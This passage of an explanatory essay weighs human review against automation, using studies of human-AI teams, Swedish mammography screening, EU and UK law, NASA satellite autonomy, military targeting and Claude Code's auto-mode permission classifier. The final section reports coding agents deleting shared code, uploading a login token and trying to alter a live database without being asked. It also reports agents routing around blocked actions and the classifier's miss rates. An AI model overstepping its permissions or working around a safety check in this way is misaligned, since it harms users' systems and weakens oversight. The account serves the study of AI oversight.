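The rule compares averages, which is reasonable for invoices but can be dangerous for rare disasters, because a company can absorb repeated £5,000 losses but not one that bankrupts it. If the worst loss is catastrophic and p is uncertain, it would be safer to use the highest plausible value of p or to forbid the action.

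The catch rate is also easy to overestimate. It applies only to the harmful actions that the machine proposes, so a clerk's skill at arithmetic adds nothing if the software never makes arithmetical mistakes. c may fall over time, because a clerk who almost never sees a bad payment may stop looking for one or lose the skill to recognise it. The same rule applies to an automated reviewer, such as a program that checks an AI coding agent's commands, though its k is usually much lower.

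### Does a person add accuracy?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest test of the common assumption that a human check can only help. This meta-analysis searched more than 5,000 papers and combined 370 comparisons from 106 suitable experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

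On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a Hedges' g of 0.23. That is a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary, and researchers conventionally call it small. But the combinations did much better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. So people usually did better with AI's help but often failed to improve on what the AI did alone.

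The result depended strongly on the task and on who was better to begin with:

| Comparison with the better of the two alone | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 |
| People better than AI when each worked alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people when each worked alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since only 34 comparisons involved them, but the difference between creative tasks and choices was statistically significant.

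Two examples from one of the experiments suggest that the benefit of combining people with AI depends on how accurate each is alone. In classifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI was 73% accurate and the combination reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI was again 73% accurate, but the combination reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine.

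The hotel task had only two possible answers, so the drop from 73% to 69% means that for every 100 reviews, people overturned four more right answers than wrong ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this kind of human check would make results worse even if it were free.

Most of these experiments used AI systems far weaker than those of 2026, and many used students or paid online volunteers, so the average of −0.23 isn't a forecast for a hospital or a data centre today. The pattern behind the average matters more. It becomes less favourable to human review as AI improves, because the AI does better alone on more decisions.

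How people and machines divide the work may also matter. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and machines in advance. Their average result was positive, but three is too few to show that this works. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer or its confidence level made no significant difference.

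Newer evidence from medicine fits the same pattern. In the diagnostic trial that Sánchez describes, doctors without GPT-4 scored 74%, doctors with access to it scored 76%, and the model alone scored 92%, so the doctors gained little of the model's advantage. This was one trial, and it used written cases instead of patients, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 should diagnose patients by itself.

AI has helped more with detecting things in images. In a trial with 685 patients, software that highlighted suspicious growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But trials like this compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't, so they don't show whether a doctor with AI does better than the AI alone.

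A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may also copy its mistakes, a tendency researchers call *automation bias*. Sánchez reports that the accuracy of people reading mammograms fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and that wrong advice misled even doctors who had been trained in AI. A company therefore can't work out c by testing how well its reviewers do without the machine. It has to give them the machine's actual output, with known errors in it, and count how many they catch.

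### Replacing one of two readers in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial was an unusually large test of removing a person from part of a decision. In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but radiologists are scarce. The trial examined whether software could decide which scans needed a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden entered the trial. A computer assigned each of them at random to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported version worked:

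1. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read scans that scored 10.
3. On scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but had instructions to read the scan before turning on the marks.
4. The software flagged roughly the top 1% as extra-high risk. Radiologists were supposed to call these women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

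The clinics had two readers check each of the riskiest scans, the 7.2% that scored 10, and one reader check each of the rest, much like the clerk who concentrates on the riskiest invoices.

Finding more cancers at screening isn't enough to show that a method is better, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening has failed to find them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported these final results. The table combines the two papers:

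| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
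| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings, and the clinics found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, the stage at which treatment tends to work best. The clinics found fewer invasive lobular cancers, 31 against 40, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

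The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if the rate was no more than 20% higher, and it met that standard. The trial therefore shows that the method is unlikely to be much worse than double reading on this measure, but doesn't establish that it is better.

MASAI also gives a reason to keep the remaining radiologist. Radiologists called back only 38.9% of the 655 women whom the software flagged as extra-high risk. If the software had called them all back, about 400 more women would have had further tests. Hernström and colleagues see this as evidence that radiologists should keep the final decision. That is reasonable, but the trial never tested the software alone, so nobody knows how many cancers it would have found or missed.

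The design makes it hard to say what caused the improvement. In the same group, the clinics removed the second reader from most scans and gave radiologists the scores and marks. The scores were supposed to make radiologists more alert on risky scans and less likely to raise false alarms on safe ones. Any of these changes might explain the extra cancers detected. The radiologists also knew which group they were reading, and the trial used one company's AI and one make of mammography machine. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or how many women had unnecessary treatment.

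Studies in other countries found similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while the reading workload fell by a third. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* adds that the benefits depend on the software and on where in the clinic's routine it is used. A clinic therefore can't assume that another product would do as well as the one in MASAI.

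### What the law requires in December 2026

A decision can pass all five tests and still need a person by law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

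Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more oversight for systems that are riskier or act more independently, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. For some systems, it may be enough to have someone who monitors the system and can stop it. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before an organisation acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

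None of this is binding yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

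Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan. Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

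In December 2023, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, made it harder for companies to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign off whatever the computer decides. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Banks decided whether to grant loans, but a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

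The court looked at what actually determines the outcome, so a decision may still fall under Article 22 if a person reviews it but nearly always follows the score. The court didn't specify how often a reviewer has to disagree with the computer. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected never objects.

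The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22, but a draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the change in early 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The data protection proposals were then moving separately from the AI rules that became law in July, so companies should check the current text before relying on it.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more permissive. It replaces the UK's version of Article 22 and allows most significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, contest the result and have a person step in. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so a company can't avoid these duties by having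 someone sign off on decisions without reviewing them. But it can let software decide first and bring in a person only when someone asks.

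## Analysing data at the sensor and sending only results

Automating the choice of which satellite pictures to send to Earth is difficult because nobody can recover a picture that the satellite has deleted. The choice otherwise seems easy to automate, since the question can be as narrow as "is there fresh lava here?" and engineers can test the software on old pictures.

In 2004, software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) began analysing pictures on board NASA's Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) satellite, choosing what to send down and planning further pictures. By January 2005 it was running the satellite's planning full time.

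### The old planning cycle

NASA launched the EO-1 satellite in November 2000 to test new cameras. One of them, Hyperion, recorded 220 bands of visible and infrared light, and a single scene from the satellite's instruments took up 13 to 48 gigabits. Many targets came into view on each orbit of about 90 minutes, but EO-1 could photograph only one or two.

Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*, describe how people used to choose:

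1. The US Geological Survey gathered requests from scientists and paying customers and listed the targets that would be visible in the coming week.
2. Its representative ranked the requests by hand and picked one for each orbit. The ranking took into account who had asked, whether they had paid and whether the event would soon be over.
3. Scientists and engineers met weekly to check the selection and choose when the satellite would send its data to a ground station.
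4. A mission planner scheduled the turns that would point the cameras and resolved any conflicts by hand.
5. Each day, staff prepared detailed commands for the next day and sent them up.

This worked well for targets that stayed the same, but badly for fires and floods. Ground stations often shipped the data on tape, which took several days. If a scientist then spotted a forest fire and wanted another picture, the request went to the next weekly meeting. Once the commands were on the satellite, changing them usually wasn't worth the risk.

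### The new loop

Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005), in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*, explain the new loop with the example of Mount Etna, a volcano in Italy:

1. Scientists send up a list of targets, and the onboard planning program, CASPER, schedules a picture of Etna.
2. Hyperion takes the picture and stores the full data on the satellite's recorder.
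3. The analysis software reads back 12 of the 220 bands, because the processor can't handle more.
4. It classifies the pixels by comparing their brightness in different bands with set thresholds. Fresh lava stands out in the infrared because it is hot.
5. It calculates a score for the picture. For volcanoes, it compares the number of hot pixels with the number in an earlier picture.
6. If the volcano shows new activity, the software marks the picture for sending and requests another. If not, the satellite doesn't send the picture and can delete it.
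7. CASPER fits the new request into the schedule, and a second program turns the schedule into commands and monitors them. The loop then starts again.

CASPER makes room for a new request by repairing the existing plan. If two observations together would use more power than the satellite has, CASPER might move or delete one. It then checks for other conflicts and continues until none remain. This took tens of minutes because the software could run only about 4 million instructions per second, compared with 2 to 3 billion on an ordinary computer of the time.

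Analysing the picture on board saves the most data when the event is small. The software examines a part of the Etna picture measuring 256 by 1,024 pixels (262,144 in all), and volcanic activity typically covers only 5 to 30 of them. The satellite can send just those pixels, with their locations and a few important bands. Chien and colleagues estimate that this reduces the data by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Deciding where to look next takes far less data than reconstructing the scene, as with the data-rate theorem.

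The summaries also arrived sooner. The operations team could guarantee room for 20 kilobytes at each ground contact, and contacts normally came every three hours. Scientists could therefore learn of an eruption the same day, while they waited for the full image.

### Which steps lost their person

Sherwood and colleagues list 16 steps in the process before and after the change. They label eight of the old steps as manual, but only one of the new ones. The main changes were:

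| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Set scientific priorities for the week | People | People |
| Select targets | People | Planning software on the ground |
| Schedule transmissions and turns | People | Planning software on the ground |
| Send instructions to the satellite | Detailed commands | Goals, which CASPER turns into a plan |
| Change priorities after a picture | People | Analysis software on the satellite |
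| Choose replacement targets | People | Analysis software on the satellite |
| Reschedule | People | CASPER |
| Send up the revised commands | Required | Not required |

People still set priorities, because no calculation could settle whether a flood matters more than a volcano. EO-1 could respond to alerts from other satellites and from instruments on the ground, and scientists decided what counted as an event for each target. Kilauea in Hawaii is active so often that a volcanologist might require several high-confidence alerts before requesting a picture, while one low-confidence alert might be enough for a quieter volcano.

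Staff on the ground also had to keep calculating the satellite's orbit and sending up corrections, usually every day, because a timing error of a few seconds matters when a picture takes only eight seconds.

The operators' position in the loop depended on the decision. They could change the week's goals, so they were on the loop for the schedule as a whole. But the satellite was in contact with the ground only five to eight times a day, for about ten minutes each time. The operators were out of the loop for any choice that the software made and carried out between contacts.

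### How large the gains were

The best-known result is that EO-1 captured over 100 times more science events per megabyte sent to Earth. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* gives the figures behind it:

| Subject | Data acquired (MB) | Data sent (MB) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | 33,750 | 294 | 115 times |
| Ice | 38,100 | 304 | 125 times |
| Floods | 25,500 | 239 | 106 times |
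| Total | 97,350 | 837 | 116 times |

So the satellite described the events it found with about a hundredth of the data, rather than finding 100 times as many eruptions. This reduction for volcanoes is much smaller than the 1,000 to 10,000 times that Chien and colleagues say the satellite can achieve when it sends only the active pixels.

Onboard analysis and replanning took minutes, while the same work on the ground could take days. But the satellite still had to pass over the target again before it could take another picture, so JPL puts the whole reaction time at several hours, down from several days.

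Sources give different figures for the money saved because they count different costs. Sherwood and colleagues find that planning the same basic service cost $1.94 million a year without the software and $0.92 million with it. JPL reports that the cost of operating the mission fell from $3.6 million in the 2005 financial year to $1.6 million in 2006, but credits the software with only about half of that drop. Both therefore put the software's saving at about $1 million a year. *Autonomous Software Improves Data Flow*, a Space.com news report, gives only the full $2 million drop, so a reader could easily credit all of it to the software.

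Much of this saving probably didn't depend on analysing pictures in space. Planning software on the ground took over target selection and scheduling, and automatic upload of goals meant that fewer operators had to work at weekends. Automating only the ground planning might have saved a good part of the money, but the mission would still have reacted slowly to eruptions.

JPL also estimated that the software could be worth $113 million over five years, but this estimate is much less convincing. All but $5 million of it comes from taking the price customers paid for ordinary pictures and assuming that the science had become ten times as valuable, although nobody had offered to pay that much.

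### How the team protected the satellite

EO-1 had cost more than $100 million, and a bad command could have destroyed it, so the team ran the new software on the data recorder's processor instead of the main flight computer. If the software crashed, the mission would usually lose some pictures but keep control of the satellite.

The team also checked important limits in several places. An instrument could overheat if it stayed on too long, so operators checked that every command to turn it on had a matching command to turn it off. CASPER scheduled the two commands together. Both the program that issued the commands and the satellite's original flight software would turn the instrument off if it had been on too long.

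These checks were not fully independent, because the team generated many of the command program's checks automatically from CASPER's model of the satellite. A mistake in the model could pass both CASPER and the command program, and modelling errors were the most common kind of fault. The team also left out several checks on urgent commands because data on the satellite's condition didn't arrive quickly enough. The original flight software's separate protections were therefore especially valuable.

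Testing every situation beforehand was impossible. The team identified 38 conditions that could vary, such as the state of an instrument or the length of an observation. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be about 270 billion (2³⁸) combinations. Each test took about two hours, and the team had time for roughly 2,400 tests. The team varied one condition at a time, planned a limited set of tests on pairs of conditions, and ran random variations around normal operation.

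The engineers then gave the software control in stages:

- In March 2003 it detected clouds on board.
- In July 2003 the satellite carried out plans that CASPER had made on the ground.
- In January 2004 the software began to plan and take science pictures by itself.
- In spring 2004 it began to choose new targets from what it found in earlier pictures.
- By 14 May 2004 it had passed four kinds of flight test five times each.

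The flight tests found problems that the ground tests had missed. The ground equipment had no real cameras, and in orbit the cameras received their commands several seconds late. The team corrected the model so that the software sent the commands earlier.

By July 2005, after about 22 months, JPL had counted roughly 25 anomalies, and the mission had lost some pictures in four of them. Anomalies were more frequent after new software releases. The satellite survived them all, which is good evidence that the protections worked, but it doesn't show that they would have stopped every dangerous command.

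Sherwood and colleagues also describe a "political" risk that the software might work but scientists on later missions would refuse to use it. They paid several scientists to help design the experiment and the software, hoping they would make it more useful and recommend it to their colleagues. They also ran far more flight tests than the project required, because users' trust matters in automation projects. By the time of their paper, teams were adapting parts of the software for two Mars missions.

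### Looking before taking the picture

EO-1 could detect clouds over a target only after taking a picture. Deleting the picture saved storage and transmission time, but the satellite had already used one of its few opportunities to take pictures on that orbit. A newer method, Dynamic Targeting, checks for clouds before taking a picture.

JPL tested it in July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a satellite the size of a briefcase, which the companies Open Cosmos and Ubotica had built and equipped. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, describe how it works:

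1. The satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs the ground it is about to reach.
2. A neural network finds the clouds in the picture.
3. The software compares the areas the camera could point at and chooses the one with the least cloud.
4. It looks up the necessary sideways tilt in a table that staff calculated beforehand.
5. The satellite, which has been tilting back during the analysis, takes the picture as it passes over.

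All this takes 60 to 90 seconds, depending on how far ahead the satellite looks. According to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), clouds can block such a satellite's view up to two-thirds of the time. If there are clouds ahead, the satellite can skip the picture and save its storage for another target.

Nobody on the ground could make this decision in time, but people still prepare for it. In 90 seconds, the Earth's rotation can move the target sideways by up to 42 kilometres, so the team calculates a correction in advance. Looking ahead at a steep angle also misaligned the camera's colour bands, so as a temporary fix the team used a cloud detector that needs only one band.

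The flight showed that a satellite can complete the loop in time, but the flight report doesn't measure how many more clear pictures resulted. The method also needs a camera that can point quickly, and *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) notes that such instruments are rare. That paper found that Dynamic Targeting made measurements of volcanic plumes much more useful when it had a good image classifier.

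Researchers are now extending the method to several satellites, so one can spot an event and others can photograph it. Ubotica expected a multiyear demonstration to begin with six spacecraft in summer 2026. SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026) reported in November that the company had also demonstrated onboard scheduling for watching the sea.

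### When the data shrinks but a person still decides

Military image analysis often reduces the data but leaves the decision to a person. The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines information from many sensors and displays possible targets to people, who decide which ones to attack.

*Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 report by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. She reports that the corps could use it to do targeting work with about 20 people that was comparable to the work of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

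This is about 99% fewer staff, but it isn't a controlled measurement. The corps developed its methods in exercises, where picking the wrong target harms nobody. Communications and other equipment had also improved since 2003, so Maven may not account for the whole reduction.

Cutting staff along with the data could also reduce the human judgment applied to each target. Some of the 2,000 people presumably just passed on messages, but others would have compared reports or questioned an identification. The corps aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to select or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared these equally, each would make 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. That might be enough time to confirm that a vehicle is a tank, but probably not to find out whether its crew is trying to surrender.

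The software also determines what those people see. If it marks a vehicle as a probable missile launcher and leaves out the video of a family loading it with furniture, the operator may approve the attack in good faith.

A fair comparison would measure wrongful attacks and missed targets as well as staff numbers. It would also measure how often operators catch errors at the pace the corps wants. If that rate is low, commanders would have to slow down or show the operators more of the original evidence.

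### Questions nobody had thought of

The main drawback of analysing data at the sensor is that scientists can't use discarded data to answer later questions. EO-1's volcano software looked for heat. If a scientist later wanted to study how plants change in the weeks before an eruption, the most useful pictures might be the ones in which the software had found no heat. Taking new pictures wouldn't help, because those weeks would be over.

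The discovery of the ozone hole shows why it matters to keep original data. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, using measurements from the ground. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had also recorded the low ozone levels, but its data-processing software had flagged the lowest values as possible errors. NASA's scientists could still map the hole because the agency had kept the original measurements, which would have been lost if the satellite had deleted suspicious values in orbit.

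Keeping everything isn't always possible, though. Sherwood and colleagues report that a camera on the Mars Odyssey spacecraft was on almost all the time, but transmission limits meant the mission could collect only 5% of its data. Since the rest was already being lost, software that searched all the camera's data for dust storms would lose less of scientific value than a fixed schedule that ignored what was in the pictures. The loss matters more when a designer could afford to send or store the data but deletes it to save money.

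One remedy is to delay deletion. When the EO-1 team tested its cloud detector, the software simulated deleting cloudy pictures but still sent them to the ground, where people could check whether each one should have been deleted. Designers can do the same whenever they change the software, and delete nothing until they know how often it is wrong.

A satellite can also send a small version of each picture, or a count of what it found. The planned software for NASA's Mars rovers would send summary statistics on dust devils and clouds when there were too many pictures to transmit. These records are small and can show that something unusual happened, but they may lack the detail needed to explain it.

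Sending random samples is the most direct protection against unforeseen questions, because the成 samples are chosen without any rule about what is interesting. Even a small sample can add a lot of data. If EO-1 had also sent a random 1% of the data it held back, it would have sent another 965 megabytes in addition to the original 837, and the overall reduction would have fallen from 116-fold to 54-fold. A 0.1% sample would have kept the reduction at about 104-fold.

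The chance that a sample includes something unexpected depends on how often that thing occurs. If the satellite keeps each rejected picture with probability q, the chance of keeping at least one of m pictures that show it is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

A 1% random sample of rejected pictures has a 63% chance of including at least one example of something that appears in 100 of them, and a 95% chance if it appears in 300. If it appears only once, the chance is 1%. Random samples are therefore good for finding patterns that the designers overlooked, but are unlikely to save a unique event.

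People can use the same samples to estimate how often the software misses what it is supposed to find. If they check 300 randomly chosen rejects and find no eruptions, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the rejects contain one. But with a 1% sample, the satellite would have to reject 30,000 pictures to supply those 300, and EO-1 took only about 27,000 in roughly its first five years. A small mission should keep a larger share of its rejects at first and reduce that share as evidence builds up.

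Operators can also give newer satellites a new task more quickly. *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (Nield, 2026) describes NAVI-Orbital, a program from JPL and the company Loft Orbital that runs a general-purpose vision and language model on a satellite. Operators can ask it to look for bridges or floods by sending a written instruction instead of writing and testing new software. In tests on the ground, it classified 7,960 images with 88.2% accuracy, but by July 2026 it had analysed only two new pictures in orbit. A new instruction also applies only to pictures that the satellite still has stored or has yet to take.

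## Replacing approval of each action with an automated check

EO-1's software mainly reduced the data people had to receive. With Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, the problem was the number of decisions people had to make. A programmer describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. Its commands can do almost anything the programmer's account can, including deleting a colleague's work.

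Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its agents, while trying to help, took steps that users hadn't intended. According to its March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, agents have deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database.

### Approving every command

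Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally read files freely but stopped for approval before every file change and every command. Users had to click often and could not start a large task and walk away. Anthropic also warns of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. This doesn't prove that they were careless, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were harmful. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, so they do push back on some requests. But people may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the gap between that rate and the 3% rejection rate for prompts doesn't measure inattention.

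Many users had removed prompts themselves, so for them the alternative to an automated check was often no check. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

### How auto mode decides

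Auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, hands most approval decisions to a second AI model, called the classifier. Since 14 August it has been the usual starting mode for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out what happens to each action:

1. Claude Code applies any rule that the user or their employer has set. A rule can allow a command, forbid it, or require a person's approval.
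2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for another way to do the task.

Claude Code sets aside the broadest "allow" rules in auto mode, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

By default, the classifier blocks actions that are hard to reverse or that reach outside the project, such as sending sensitive data to an outside address, running code straight from the internet, deleting data in bulk from cloud storage, changing live systems, and destroying files that existed before the session. It allows routine work such as installing software that the project already lists as necessary. Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to deploy anything until they have looked at it. But Claude Code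 shortens long conversations to save space, which can remove the message that set the limit, so only a written rule guarantees that the limit will hold.

The classifier works from less information than a person at the screen has. It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, except for simple lookups. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve an action it should block. It also leaves out the results of commands, because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. As a result, if an agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent got that ID from a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

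Anthropic tried giving the classifier more input, but it performed worse on the company's test of overeager actions. When given only the actions, the classifier missed fewer dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier decides in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. In Anthropic's March tests it wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged. It cut the share of wrongly blocked actions to 0.4%, but it also cleared some dangerous actions, which raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

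### When control returns to the user

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Auto mode resumes once the user approves one. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total.

At a false-block rate of 0.4%, the classifier would check about 5,000 harmless actions before mistakenly blocking 20. Three mistaken blocks in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but they often have a common cause. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

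In March, Claude Code ended a session that reached either limit if nobody was there to ask. According to the later documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so in these sessions the limits no longer bring in a person or stop the agent.

A user watching in auto mode, like the sailor who can switch Phalanx off, can stop the system but can't react in time to block an action that takes effect in a fraction of a second. The user is therefore on the loop for the session but out of the loop for such a command.

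### Testing people and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from 1,053 testers it hired through a research company to do coding work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the test was about. Approving the command did nothing, because only the text on the screen had changed.

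The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

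People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat.

The study's main weakness is that the testers weren't working on their own projects. An engineer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a prompt than someone who will never see the code again. The testers may have been more careful because they knew about the evaluation, but probably not enough to make up for this. Still, engineers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

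Some of the fall from 17% to 5% over a session could also reflect different people rather than the same people getting tired, if the dangerous prompt didn't appear at random points. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them will reach the fiftieth sooner than someone who reads each one.

The study also doesn't measure how often a reviewer blocks safe commands. A reviewer who blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. The classifier's 0.4% false-block rate shows that it doesn't do this, but that rate comes from a separate test on 10,000 of Anthropic employees' own actions. And because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, the study provides little evidence about commands that are harmful only because of something the user knows.

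### Harm and output in real use

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to such analysis. An AI model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Unrequested harm at level 7 or above occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

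These were real projects with real consequences, which the tester study lacked. But users chose their own mode, and someone about to change a live system may switch to manual approval because the work is dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, for example because of actions the classifier has already blocked, the auto-mode percentage will be lower for that reason alone. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but doesn't prove it.

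The productivity figures have a similar problem. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), another Anthropic article, reports that among companies on the Team and Enterprise plans that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The agent also worked nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The longer stretches follow almost directly from removing prompts. The 25% increase is harder to interpret, because keen users of coding agents are probably quicker to adopt a new mode, and pull requests range from a spelling correction to a week's work.

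Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests the next morning. At Gusto, a business software company, the classifier blocked at least one action in roughly 10% of sessions. It therefore intervenes in ordinary work, but this figure doesn't measure how often the blocks were correct.

### What a second look is worth

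A company that already uses the classifier needs to know how often people block the dangerous commands that the classifier allows. In the tester study, people blocked 6 of these 116 commands, or 5.2%. Those 6 are 0.57% of all 1,053 commands.

If people and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have blocked about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They blocked far fewer, perhaps because those commands were also harder for people to recognise. Adding a person would have raised the overall catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

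The break-even rule for human review turns this into money. The calculation needs three inputs, two of which are assumptions:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that are harmful | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed |
| Cost of one review | $0.83 | Assumed: 30 seconds at $100 an hour |
| Extra harmful actions caught | 0.57% | Tester study |

Leaving aside the cost of wrongly blocking good commands, review pays when the average loss from a harmful action is more than

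$0.83 ÷ (0.001 × 0.0057) ≈ $146,000

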